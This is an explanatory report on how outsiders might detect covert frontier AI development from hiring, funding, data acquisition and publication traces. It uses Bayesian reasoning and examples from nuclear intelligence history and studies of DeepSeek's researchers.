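# Detecting Frontier AI Development from Hiring, Funding, Data Acquisition and Publication

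## What outsiders can observe about an AI developer besides its chips

Frontier AI development is the training of general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Outsiders trying to identify which organisations do this usually start with hardware, because a large model takes many specialised chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. But developers also hire specialists, raise money, acquire training data and decide how much of their work to publish, and these activities leave traces that outsiders can see. A *non-compute signal* is a visible sign of AI development other than chips, data centres or electricity use. How reliably these signals show who is building advanced AI matters to intelligence services that watch rival states, and would matter to inspectors if states ever agreed to limit the technology.

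A *frontier AI developer* is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. That level rises, so an organisation can drop out of the category if it stops improving its models. A *covert programme* is AI development whose existence, scale or purpose somebody deliberately conceals. Concealing any one of the three is enough. A famous company that hides a second, larger project from its government runs a covert programme, and so does a ministry that openly funds a language institute but lies about its purpose. Ordinary commercial secrecy is a borderline case. Read literally, the definition covers a company that declines to disclose the size of its training runs, but the term is useful mainly where a developer hides something from a government or treaty body that has reason to ask.

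### From founding to first model

If five researchers leave a large AI laboratory in the same spring and register a company to build their own model, the registry will typically list the company's name, address, date and directors, but almost nothing about what it will do. A description such as "software development" could apply equally to a frontier laboratory or a maker of payroll apps, so nobody would find the company by reading the registry alone. The entry becomes useful once other evidence has drawn attention to the company, because investigators can use it to connect the directors to each other and to any other companies they run.

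Recruiting is hard to hide because the field is small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier development plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands, or tens of millions if the count includes every software engineer and chip company employee. In the narrower group, colleagues notice who has left, and few organizations could plausibly have placed a job advert that asks for experience training very large models. Any recruit could also inform outsiders about the project. This signal may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Scher expects that AI systems may come to do most of it, and a project could then make considerable progress without hiring researchers away from other companies.

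Salaries and rented computing soon exceed the founders' savings. If the founders turn to private investors, there may be an announcement, a filing where the law requires one, or only rumors. Their payments to staff and cloud providers are much less public. The bank sees them, and a government with the legal power or technical means to look may see them too. Scher suggests that states use this kind of access, in the form of financial intelligence, to detect chip rentals and hiring. A project that a state funds from an existing budget may leave no trace of fundraising.

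The company also needs data. Its crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, leave entries in the logs of the sites they visit. It may buy licences from publishers or pay contractors to write and grade example answers. It may also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, whose owner then receives an unusual stream of queries. A website operator, a contractor or a competitor holds each of these traces, and others learn of them only if that party notices and decides to talk.

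Meanwhile the founders, who used to publish several papers a year, have published nothing. This absence is a signal, but people stop publishing for many reasons, such as moving to a product job or following a cautious lawyer's advice. Other developers publish freely, to attract recruits or out of conviction. Scher thinks that even under an international ban, some researchers might post their findings or organise events for ideological reasons, which would make them easy to catch.

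Eighteen months after registration, the company releases its model, and outsiders no longer have to guess whether it is developing one. A covert programme may never release a model publicly. We can therefore measure *lead time*, the interval between a signal's first public appearance and the developer's first major model, only for developers that eventually disclosed their work. Developers that never intended to do so may behave quite differently, so past lead times may be a poor guide to them.

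### Why chips are not enough

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, base their main proposals on chips because a physical asset is easier to control than data or algorithms. But Scher argues that if an agreement capped only computing power, capabilities would keep rising through better methods and data. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 therefore restricts research as well as chips, and someone would have to verify compliance with the research restrictions. Much of that research needs little hardware. Peter Barnett, whose 2025 study Scher cites, looked at the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. He found that around half of them had taken less than the capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop, or about 10<sup>21</sup> floating-point operations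 (FLOP) of total computation. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, so developing a new method can take one ten-thousandth as much computation as the training run that finally uses it. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, though the paper does not examine the question closely. Testing an idea at scale takes far more computing and makes a project easier to spot, but until then outsiders may have only people, money and papers to observe.

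### Discovery, assessment and assurance

Outsiders can use evidence about AI development for three tasks, and evidence that is good for one can be nearly useless for another. *Discovery* means finding an unknown programme, *assessment* means judging the scale and purpose of a known one, and *assurance* means gaining confidence that none exists.

Finding a covert AI project could mean searching the whole world, so the searcher has to start from the people and organisations capable of the work. Scher compares this with past hunts for secret weapons programmes and thinks AI research looks harder to find, since only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising tools, and suggests modelling whistleblower rewards on the US securities regulator's scheme, which offers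 informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues note that a project could counter such efforts by staying small and secretive. Hiring, funding and publication traces probably help most at the start of a search, by narrowing the list of people to investigate.

The draft treaty would ban frontier capabilities research but let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep serving their existing models. Inspectors would already know which companies to examine, and finding machine-learning researchers at one of them would not indicate a violation. Inspectors would need to know how many researchers it employed, what skills they had and what they were working on. Headcount and spending bear directly on the scale of the work, but its purpose is harder to determine because the skills needed to keep an existing model running overlap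 with those needed to build a better one.

Confirming that no programme exists is even harder than detecting one, because a single authentic document can establish that a programme exists, but no single document can establish that none does. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. An empty search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find a programme if one existed. That likelihood may be fairly high for a very large training run, but it is close to nil for a dozen researchers with eight chips if the search relies on physical means. This suggests that outsiders could not confirm full compliance with a treaty that promised to end all such research.

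A legal ban would change what these traces mean. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties and the resulting stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to around 1–10% of its earlier level, and expects investment to shrink as well. A funding round for a new AI laboratory is routine today but would be glaring after a ban, so a careful violator would avoid one.

### The intelligence analyst and the treaty verifier

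Suppose that, a few years into a treaty, a dozen researchers in one country leave their posts within months of each other, stop publishing and name no new employer. An informant then reports a secret laboratory. An *intelligence analyst*, who estimates a rival's activity from partial evidence and without the rival's consent, might put the probability of a covert programme at 60%. A government can respond to that estimate by gathering more intelligence on the country or tightening export controls. A wrong estimate may do great harm, but neither the government nor the analyst has to justify it to the rival.

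A *treaty verifier* checks compliance with an agreed rule and must justify findings to the parties. The accused state will ask to see the evidence. It will say that the researchers went into finance, which may be true. An informant's report is of little use if showing it would expose the informant. Sixty per cent confidence based on such evidence is not enough for a finding of violation.

Unlike a verifier, however, the analyst has no right to ask questions. Harack and colleagues describe cooperative verification as an exchange between a Prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance credibly, and a Verifier, who draws inferences from all the available information. They contrast this with unilateral techniques such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations. Wasil and colleagues make a similar distinction between "national technical means", which a state can use with little or no access,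 and "access-dependent methods", which are inspections that the suspected state must approve.

Cooperation also matters because it helps compliant parties show that they are compliant. Harack and colleagues list this as one of three purposes of verification, along with detecting and deterring violations. Secret intelligence can detect violations, and it can deter a state that knows how closely its rivals are watching. But it does little to help a state show its compliance, because the watchers will not say what they have seen or whether it satisfied them.

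Rights of access can be weaker in practice than on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections of any facility in any member state, which the state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has yet requested one. Perhaps no government has wanted to accuse another so publicly when it would have to show its evidence.

In practice the two roles overlap. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorise each side to use its own technical means of intelligence for verification, and forbid interference with the other side's monitoring. A verifier also doesn't need certainty. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough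 to be effective. In a layered system, a weak signal can be useful by prompting a stronger check. Scher allows that even polygraphs could be useful in this way, although scientists have not established their reliability as screening tools. Hiring, funding and publication traces seem likely to serve the same purpose, giving a verifier grounds to ask a question or request access, but seldom enough evidence for a finding.

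### Who wants detection in 2026

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends joint work with the Department of Energy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Council to assess what foreign frontier AI projects mean for national security, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also read the plan as an instruction to monitor such projects. An agency has to find a project before it can assess it, so the recommendation also requires detecting these projects.

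The demand is much weaker between Washington and Beijing. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, the first under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold another round of dialogue in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). By mid-November both sides had confirmed November 27 for that round, according to a Taiwanese news report (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build, so neither gives a verifier anything to check.

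The incident channel could still create some demand for independent knowledge. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents from one country getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government could more easily believe such an assurance if it already had its own information about who was running which systems.

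A treaty that would need verifiers looks distant. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". When Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They did reach an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Hiring and funding traces would do little to help, because the understanding governs how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to develop it.

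## How much one indicator should change an estimate

When a dozen researchers leave their posts and stop publishing, an analyst should think a covert programme somewhat more likely than before. How much more likely depends on how rare such programmes are and on how often researchers drop out of view for other reasons. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

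posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the analyst's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a signal favours the hypothesis that an organisation has a frontier AI programme. It is the *hit rate*, the share of real programmes that show the signal, divided by the *false-alarm rate*, the share of organisations without a programme that show it. A signal with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate, however striking it looks, because it is equally common among organisations with and without a programme.

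### Why most flags would be false

In this invented example, analysts watch 2,000 organisations, 10 of which run covert programmes. The *base rate*, the share of watched organisations that run one, is 0.5%, so the prior odds are 10 to 1,990, or 1 to 199. A certain hiring pattern appears at 80% of the organisations with covert programmes and 5% of those without one, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 16. The pattern therefore raises the odds to 16 to 199, a probability of about 7%, so an organisation that shows it still probably has no covert programme. Counting organisations gives the same result, since the pattern would appear at 8 of the 10 with covert programmes and about 100 of the 1,990 others.

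Most flags are false because there are 199 innocent organisations for every real programme. Raising the hit rate to 100% would make a flag right only 9% of the time, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would make it right 29% of the time. The analysts would therefore gain more by checking for innocent explanations, such as a new product or a university contract, than by trying to flag every real programme.

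Analysts could also start with a pool in which real programmes are more common, such as the few organisations capable of the work. If 5 organisations in a pool of 100 had real programmes, 46% of the organisations showing the same hiring pattern would have one. But analysts can use each piece of evidence only once. If they chose the pool by looking for companies that hire specialists in large models, the starting odds already reflect that hiring, and it cannot raise them again.

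Nobody has measured the hit rate or the false-alarm rate for covert AI programmes. Analysts can estimate a rough hit rate from developers that later went public, and get some idea of the false-alarm rate from AI firms that looked like frontier developers but were not. However, programmes that nobody ever detected are missing from the record. Analysts can still try a range of values. If the hit rate lay between 50% and 90% and the false-alarm rate between 2% and 10%, the likelihood ratio would lie between 5 and 45. With the same base rate, a flag would be right between 2% and 18% of the time, so even under the most generous of these assumptions, one signal would not make a programme probable.

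### When two signals overlap

A second signal can raise the estimate substantially if it is independent of the first. Suppose the analysts also look for large funding rounds, which have the same hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose too that the signals are independent, so that among companies without a programme, those with the hiring pattern are no more likely than the others to have raised a large sum. The analysts could then multiply the two ratios to get 256, and an organisation that showed both signals would have a 56% chance of running a programme.

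In practice, companies hire because they have raised money. An innocent start-up that has just raised a large round to build AI software for hospitals will probably recruit machine-learning engineers. Suppose that, among companies with the hiring pattern, 40% of the innocent ones and 80% of the real programmes have also raised a large sum. The second signal then has a ratio of only 2, and the probability rises to 14% instead of 56%.

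| Signals seen | Combined likelihood ratio | Real programmes | Innocent organisations | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Hiring pattern | 16 | 8 | about 100 | 7% |
| Hiring pattern and an independent second signal | 256 | about 6 | about 5 | 56% |
| Hiring pattern and an overlapping second signal | 32 | about 6 | about 40 | 14% |

The likelihood ratio for a second signal must come from organisations that already show the first. Hiring, funding and data purchases all follow from having a large budget and an interest in AI, and many companies that are not developing frontier AI have both. An analyst who multiplies the signals' separate ratios will therefore be far too confident.

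Agreement between different observers can mislead in the same way. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German intelligence assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. India had promised foreign suppliers not to misuse their nuclear technology, and American and West German analysts assumed it would keep to these safeguards. British analysts acknowledged that India might evade them at its Canadian reactors, but removed this judgement before sharing their assessment with allied services. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion that it had prepared using foreign-supplied technology. Anyone who had seen the agencies agree and counted each as an independent opinion would have been much too sure that India would keep to the safeguards.

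### What a clean search is worth

A treaty verifier often needs to calculate how much a search that found nothing should lower its estimate. The verifier might start with a 10% probability that a state has a secret programme, then conduct a search that finds 70% of such programmes and never raises a false alarm. A state with a programme would pass this search 30% of the time and a compliant state would always pass, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 0.3 to 9, which is a probability of about 3%.

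That is less reassuring the more states the verifier has to clear. If thirty states with the same starting probability each passed such a search, one of them would still probably have a programme. A second search would lower the probability for each state to about 1% if its chance of finding a programme were independent of the first search. But if both searches relied on satellite images and the programme occupied a rented office, the second would add nothing.

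Suppose a search would find only 5% of projects like the small one described earlier, with a dozen researchers and eight chips. By the same calculation, finding nothing lowers the probability of such a project from 10% to about 9.5%.

### When the odds justify action

A probability alone cannot settle what to do. Acting against an innocent organisation does some harm, which we can call F, for false alarm. Failing to act against a real programme does another harm, M, for miss. Both are costs over and above those of the right decision. If the probability of a programme is *p*, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × F and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × M. Acting is the better choice when *p* × M is larger than (1 − *p*) × F, or, after rearranging:

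*p* / (1 − *p*) > F / M

A government should act when the odds that a programme exists exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss.

The threshold for opening an inquiry can be very low, because a needless inquiry only uses some staff time and perhaps annoys a company. If missing a real programme would be fifty times as bad as opening a needless inquiry, the threshold is odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%. The hiring pattern in the example is above that, at 7%. The analysts would open more than a hundred inquiries to find eight programmes, which might well be worth it. If they had the staff for only twenty, each needless inquiry would take the place of a useful one, and the threshold would rise.

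Sabotage requires stronger evidence, because an attack on an innocent laboratory could injure people and provoke retaliation. If such an attack were nine times as bad as leaving a real programme alone, the government would need odds of at least 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, that the programme was real. Two strong, independent signals give only 56% in the example, and a third would need a likelihood ratio of about 7 to reach the threshold. A miss also usually does less harm here, because a government that refrains from sabotage today can investigate further and decide next month. This is less true if the programme is close to finishing something dangerous. Governments that used mutual sabotage as a deterrent would have to work with the same thresholds.

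A finding that a state has broken a treaty lies somewhere in between. A verifier who insists on 95% certainty treats a false accusation as 19 times as bad as a missed violation. If an analyst thinks a programme is 60% likely, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which is enough for a finding only if a false accusation is less than 1.5 times as bad as a missed violation.

Banks set a low threshold when their software screens customers for money laundering. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one customer in 10,000 launders money, and that a screening rule catches 90% of launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million customers, the rule would catch 90 launderers and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. A bank can accept this if a clerk can clear most alerts in a few minutes. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a bank has every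 customer's payment records in a standard form and can ask the customer to explain them, while someone watching AI developers has scattered traces and often no right to ask. A bank also handles enough alerts to notice when a rule works badly and change it. Ten covert programmes would be too few for that, even if analysts eventually learned about all of them.

Governments may also misjudge how much harm each kind of error does. An article from NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that security policy design leans heavily towards detecting threats as early as possible. After a war, people ask whether earlier action would have prevented it. The article also argues that framing choices this way can lead to avoidable violence, and raises the possibility that President Kennedy exaggerated the threat from Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. If he did, he risked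 nuclear war unnecessarily. A policy that counts only the harm from missed threats sets F close to zero, and the formula then gives a threshold for action that almost any evidence would meet.

### How far to trust an official's 90%

The threshold is useful only if the probability is well calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Every official was given 30 to 40 statements on military, political and economic questions, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They erred more by believing false statements than by doubting true ones.

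When officials claimed odds of 9 to 1, their accuracy justified odds of only about 1.3 to 1. A minister who sensibly refused to approve sabotage below a 90% probability, but relied on intuitions like these, would be approving it when the actual probability was 57%.

These were quick survey answers, and a considered intelligence estimate may be better. The study cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were systematically underconfident. It also seems possible to reduce overconfidence, since two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. But it would probably be unwise to multiply several likelihood ratios estimated by feel, because the errors would compound.

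### The record of nuclear forecasting

Estimates of other countries' nuclear weapons programmes are perhaps the closest precedent with a measured record. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions made between 1957 and 1966 in National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal joint judgements by the US intelligence agencies. Close to 80% of those specific enough to test were correct, but accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s.

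According to the study's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, in 1957 and 1958 the agencies predicted proliferation 32 times and were right 14 times. They predicted restraint 11 times and were right 7 times. These figures imply that they correctly predicted 14 of the 18 cases of proliferation, a hit rate of 78%, but also predicted proliferation in 18 of the 25 cases where it did not occur, a false-alarm rate of 72%. The likelihood ratio was about 1.1, so a warning from the agencies in those years was almost worthless as evidence, even though they caught most of the real cases.

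From 1960 to 1966 the hit rate was almost unchanged, at 77%, but the false-alarm rate had fallen to 8%, so the likelihood ratio was about 9.6. All the improvement came from accusing fewer countries that were not seeking weapons. Forecasts made with 100% probability also became more accurate. In the first period 6 of 14 came true, and in the second 29 of 31 did.

Miller attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from their early failures, and the appendix argues against several alternatives. The forecasts improved most for Japan and allies in Europe, which the United States was not photographing for this purpose with its Corona spy satellites. The satellites are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although they were introduced just before it, in mid-1959. Nor did the agencies improve their record by making vaguer statements, since the share too vague to test was slightly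 higher in the 1950s. They seem to have become better at judging whether a government wanted the bomb. In the 1960s, for instance, they recognised that domestic politics and fear of Soviet reactions would hold West Germany back.

Other scholars read the wider record less favourably. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of work by the political scientists Montgomery and Mount, covered 16 of the 25 states that by most accounts had tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery later counted nine overestimates among 16 countries, and quotes his view that assessments of North Korea "seem to track policy closely".

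Bollfrass disagrees. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, he calculates that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Part of the conflict may come from what each scholar counts. If the agencies wrote ten accurate reports and one alarmist one about a country, it could count as an overestimate in a tally of countries but as 91% accuracy in a tally of reports. The choice of countries matters more here. A sample of only states that tried to build the bomb can show whether the agencies misjudged their progress, but it cannot give a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the states that never tried.

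*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) points out that the dates on which nuclear programmes began and ended are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold up under a different choice of dates. Miller's findings hold up under one such check. Using another scholar's list of which countries were pursuing weapons lowers the share of correct assessments only to 75%.

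It can be hard to say whether an alarm was false, as it is with Argentina's nuclear programme. From 1978 Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which only about a dozen people in the country fully knew about, and it persistently resisted inspections. Bollfrass concludes that Argentina probably never intended to build a bomb, although its behaviour looked like a weapons programme, and that a nationalist insistence on independence explains much of what it did. In the two countries he studied, analysts usually described current capabilities accurately but had far more difficulty with intentions, and more raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably help.

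Someone estimating covert AI development should not expect to match the accuracy of the agencies' proliferation warnings in the 1960s. The first reason is the base rate. The agencies assessed only a short list of plausible countries, so 36% of their cases from 1960 to 1966 involved proliferation. At that base rate, a likelihood ratio of 9.6 made their warnings right 84% of the time. If 10 of 2,000 organisations had covert programmes, the same likelihood ratio would make a warning right less than 5% of the time.

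The agencies also assessed the same countries repeatedly, including West Germany and Japan 20 times each, and usually looked ten years ahead. An AI company, by contrast, may not exist when the analyst draws up the list, and can train a model within two years. The quality of the available traces is another problem. Bollfrass found that assessments were typically less accurate for nuclear programmes that relied heavily on imports, although one might expect foreign purchases to reveal a programme. Assessments also became less accurate as programmes grew larger and more complex, which suggests that a hidden project inside a large technology company may be hard to find.

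### Iraq's aluminium tubes

One notorious misreading of a single indicator began in 2001, when US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that the tubes were probably for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In a document from that summer, quoted in a Brookings article, the CIA wrote that the tubes' dimensions matched those of the Zippe centrifuge, a publicly available design from the 1950s. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that they did not match any of Zippe's designs.

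The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy believed at the time that the tubes were instead for conventional rockets, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence of any other purpose. The Senate committee also concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Its report found that the main conclusions of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

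A likelihood ratio makes the mistake easier to see. Much of the argument was about whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. If they could, that would have shown only that the purchase was compatible with a nuclear programme. Analysts also needed to know how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes without one. Iraq needed tubes for its rockets whether or not it was enriching uranium, so the purchase was nearly as likely without a nuclear programme as with one. The ratio was therefore close to 1, and the tubes should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. The secrecy and scale of a purchase do not distinguish the two explanations if a rocket factory would also buy secretly and in bulk.

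Civilian nuclear power is a broader example of the same problem. Miller finds that the link between nuclear energy programmes and the spread of nuclear weapons is overstated. An energy programme gives a state more technical capacity to build a bomb, but it also makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected and sanctions more costly. The capacity is therefore a poor guide to what the state will do.

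An AI developer's purchases and recruits are harder to interpret than the tubes in one respect. Engineers could measure the tubes and compare them with the different requirements of a rocket and a centrifuge, but training language models takes the same skills at a translation service as in a covert programme. An analyst would have to look for something the innocent explanation does not require, such as a team far larger than any translation service could use. Even that might only mean that the company had raised too much money and was spending it badly.

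## Hiring and the movement of researchers

An outsider who wants to know whether a team is too large for its stated purpose has to count its members without the employer's help, but much of the information needed for a rough count is public. Organisations advertise jobs, and people describe their careers on professional networks such as LinkedIn. Scientific papers list each author's institution, and conference programmes list speakers and their employers. Governments also have visa and border records that are not public.

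A job advert has to describe the work well enough to attract people who can do it, so it can reveal a lot about what a company is doing. If a company wants engineers who can keep a training run going across thousands of chips, it probably has the chips or expects to get them. But a company can recruit through friends without advertising, or leave up an advert for a post it cannot afford to fill. People write their own professional profiles and can include false information. Conference talks and affiliations on papers are harder to invent, because talks have audiences and co-authors will read the affiliations.

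To infer a project from these traces, an analyst would list the people with the rare skills it needs, find out where each normally works, and look for several who leave for the same destination at about the same time. During the Second World War, a physicist in Birmingham did much of this using published journals.

### Rudolf Peierls and the German lecture lists

During the Second World War, British intelligence asked Rudolf Peierls, through an intermediary, how it could discover what Germany was doing about atomic energy. Peierls, a German-born theoretical physicist at the University of Birmingham, suggested watching the people who would probably be involved, to see whether they were away from their universities or had a lot of visitors. He recalled this in an interview with the historian Mark Walker, *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls* (American Institute of Physics, 1985).

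Peierls wrote a list of names, beginning with Werner Heisenberg. The reply was that this was a peculiar choice, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and there was no record that he had left the country. Peierls was horrified and decided to do some intelligence work of his own, using publications. He says that British scientific intelligence later improved under a very good man.

Each semester the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* printed a list of the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls found that almost all the physicists were in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because many physicists there had left for war work, including work on the bomb. He trusted the German lists because people at a university would notice if it announced a lecturer who was not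 there. To hide a mass departure, the government would have had to announce false courses at universities all over the country.

There were some exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing, apart from a very formal lecture in Vienna that contained nothing new. A paper from Leipzig, evidently based on a student's thesis, thanked the physicist Friedrich Hund for his help but did not mention Heisenberg, although the subject would have interested him. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". Peierls also noted who was writing the summaries of recent papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation in the journal *Physikalische Berichte*, and found that Karl Wirtz was one of them. He used such clues to compile a list of people who were probably involved, though he admits that he missed some. His main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

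He was right about both men. Walker (2014) explains in *Eine Waffenschmiede* that the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics at the start of the war to make it the centre of its nuclear fission research. Heisenberg advised the institute at first and became its director in 1942. He, Wirtz and several colleagues worked on reactors and isotope separation, knowing these were two different paths to an atomic bomb.

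The lecture lists were much better evidence about the size of the German project than about whether it existed. A crash programme would have taken many physicists away from teaching, so the lists would probably have looked abnormal. Suppose the chance of normal lists was 5% if Germany had a crash programme and 90% if it did not. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 to 18, enough to reduce an even chance of a crash programme to about 5%. A project with a few dozen scientists would hardly have affected the lists, so normal lists could not rule one out. Peierls detected the smaller project by examining individuals.

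He told this story forty years later, when he knew how it had ended, so he may have remembered the clues that turned out to be right better than the wrong ones. He knew Leipzig, and a stranger might not have noticed whom the student failed to thank. The method also depended on German physicists having public teaching posts. Many of the people who train frontier AI models work for companies, which don't publish lecture lists, so a modern analyst has to use papers and profiles to work out where they normally are.

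### How many people to watch

Anyone who repeats this exercise for AI must first decide whom to list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from thousands of people to tens of millions. The low end covers only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

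The choice of list greatly affects the number of false alarms. For example, a covert programme might have 50 technical staff, and a rule might flag anyone on the list who drops out of public view. The rule catches 80% of the covert staff on the list, and each year it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else on it. A longer list includes more of the covert staff, but also far more innocent people who could be wrongly flagged.

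| Who is on the list | Size of list | Covert staff on it | Covert staff flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of frontier companies | 3,000 | 20 | 16 | about 30 | 35% |
| Wider group of relevant researchers | 30,000 | 40 | 32 | about 300 | 10% |
| All software engineers and AI chip company staff | 30 million | 50 | 40 | about 300,000 | 0.01% |

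The last row is probably too optimistic. Well-known AI researchers rarely disappear from papers and profiles, but most software engineers never publish, and many keep no public profile, so the false-alarm rate would rise as the list gets longer. However, a covert programme could avoid the shortest list by hiring able people who are still unknown.

Looking for groups of departures from the same employer removes many false alarms. With the middle list, the rule flags about 300 innocent people a year. If they came evenly from 100 employers, each employer would lose about three. If they also left independently, the chance that any employer would lose twelve or more in a year would be less than 1%, so a loss of that size would deserve attention.

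People often leave together for innocent reasons. A company cancels a project, or a popular manager founds a start-up and takes half the team. Someone with no known employer afterwards could be working at a secret laboratory, caring for a new baby or waiting for a non-compete clause to expire. Before treating twelve such people as a group, an analyst would want evidence that connects them, such as a shared office address or a move to the same city.

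A covert project may also require no departures, because an established company can staff it with existing employees, whose profiles need not change. The analyst would then have to rely on subtler changes, like the missing acknowledgement in the Leipzig thesis.

### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Published author lists allow a much more detailed reconstruction of researchers' careers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) identified 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked these people up in OpenAlex, an open research catalogue with author profiles, and used scripts to compile their institutional histories. They found profiles for 211 authors, 201 of which included affiliations.

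Of those 201 researchers, 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation, and 111 had only Chinese affiliations. Only 49 had any link to an American institution, and 31 of these had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers without foreign help. An analyst who looked only for people returning from American laboratories would have missed most of the team.

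DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model, from December 2024, lists 148 people in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. Thirty-one people appear on all five papers, which suggests a stable core. Much of the apparent growth in the team during 2024 came from a change in how DeepSeek gave credit. The number of authors rose from 86 in January to 156 in May, but the January paper also named 53 contributors, mostly data annotators, whom it did not count as authors. Including them brings the January total to 139.

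The Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers in June 2026, covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, close to the earlier figure of 55.2%. However, affiliations were known for only 76% of all authors, down from 90%. One possible reason is that DeepSeek hired more young people who had published little before they joined. If so, the method works worst for new recruits, whom an analyst most needs to know about when a project is growing.

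Both studies describe a company that had chosen to publish its researchers' names. A covert programme would not do that, so an analyst would need to get the names some other way before tracing anyone's career.

### When the database has the wrong person

Some of the career histories in the DeepSeek study may be wrong. Its list of American institutions includes a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Texas, the drug company Pfizer and Zero to Three, a charity for young children. A language-model engineer could have worked at any of these, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex confused some authors with other people of the same name.

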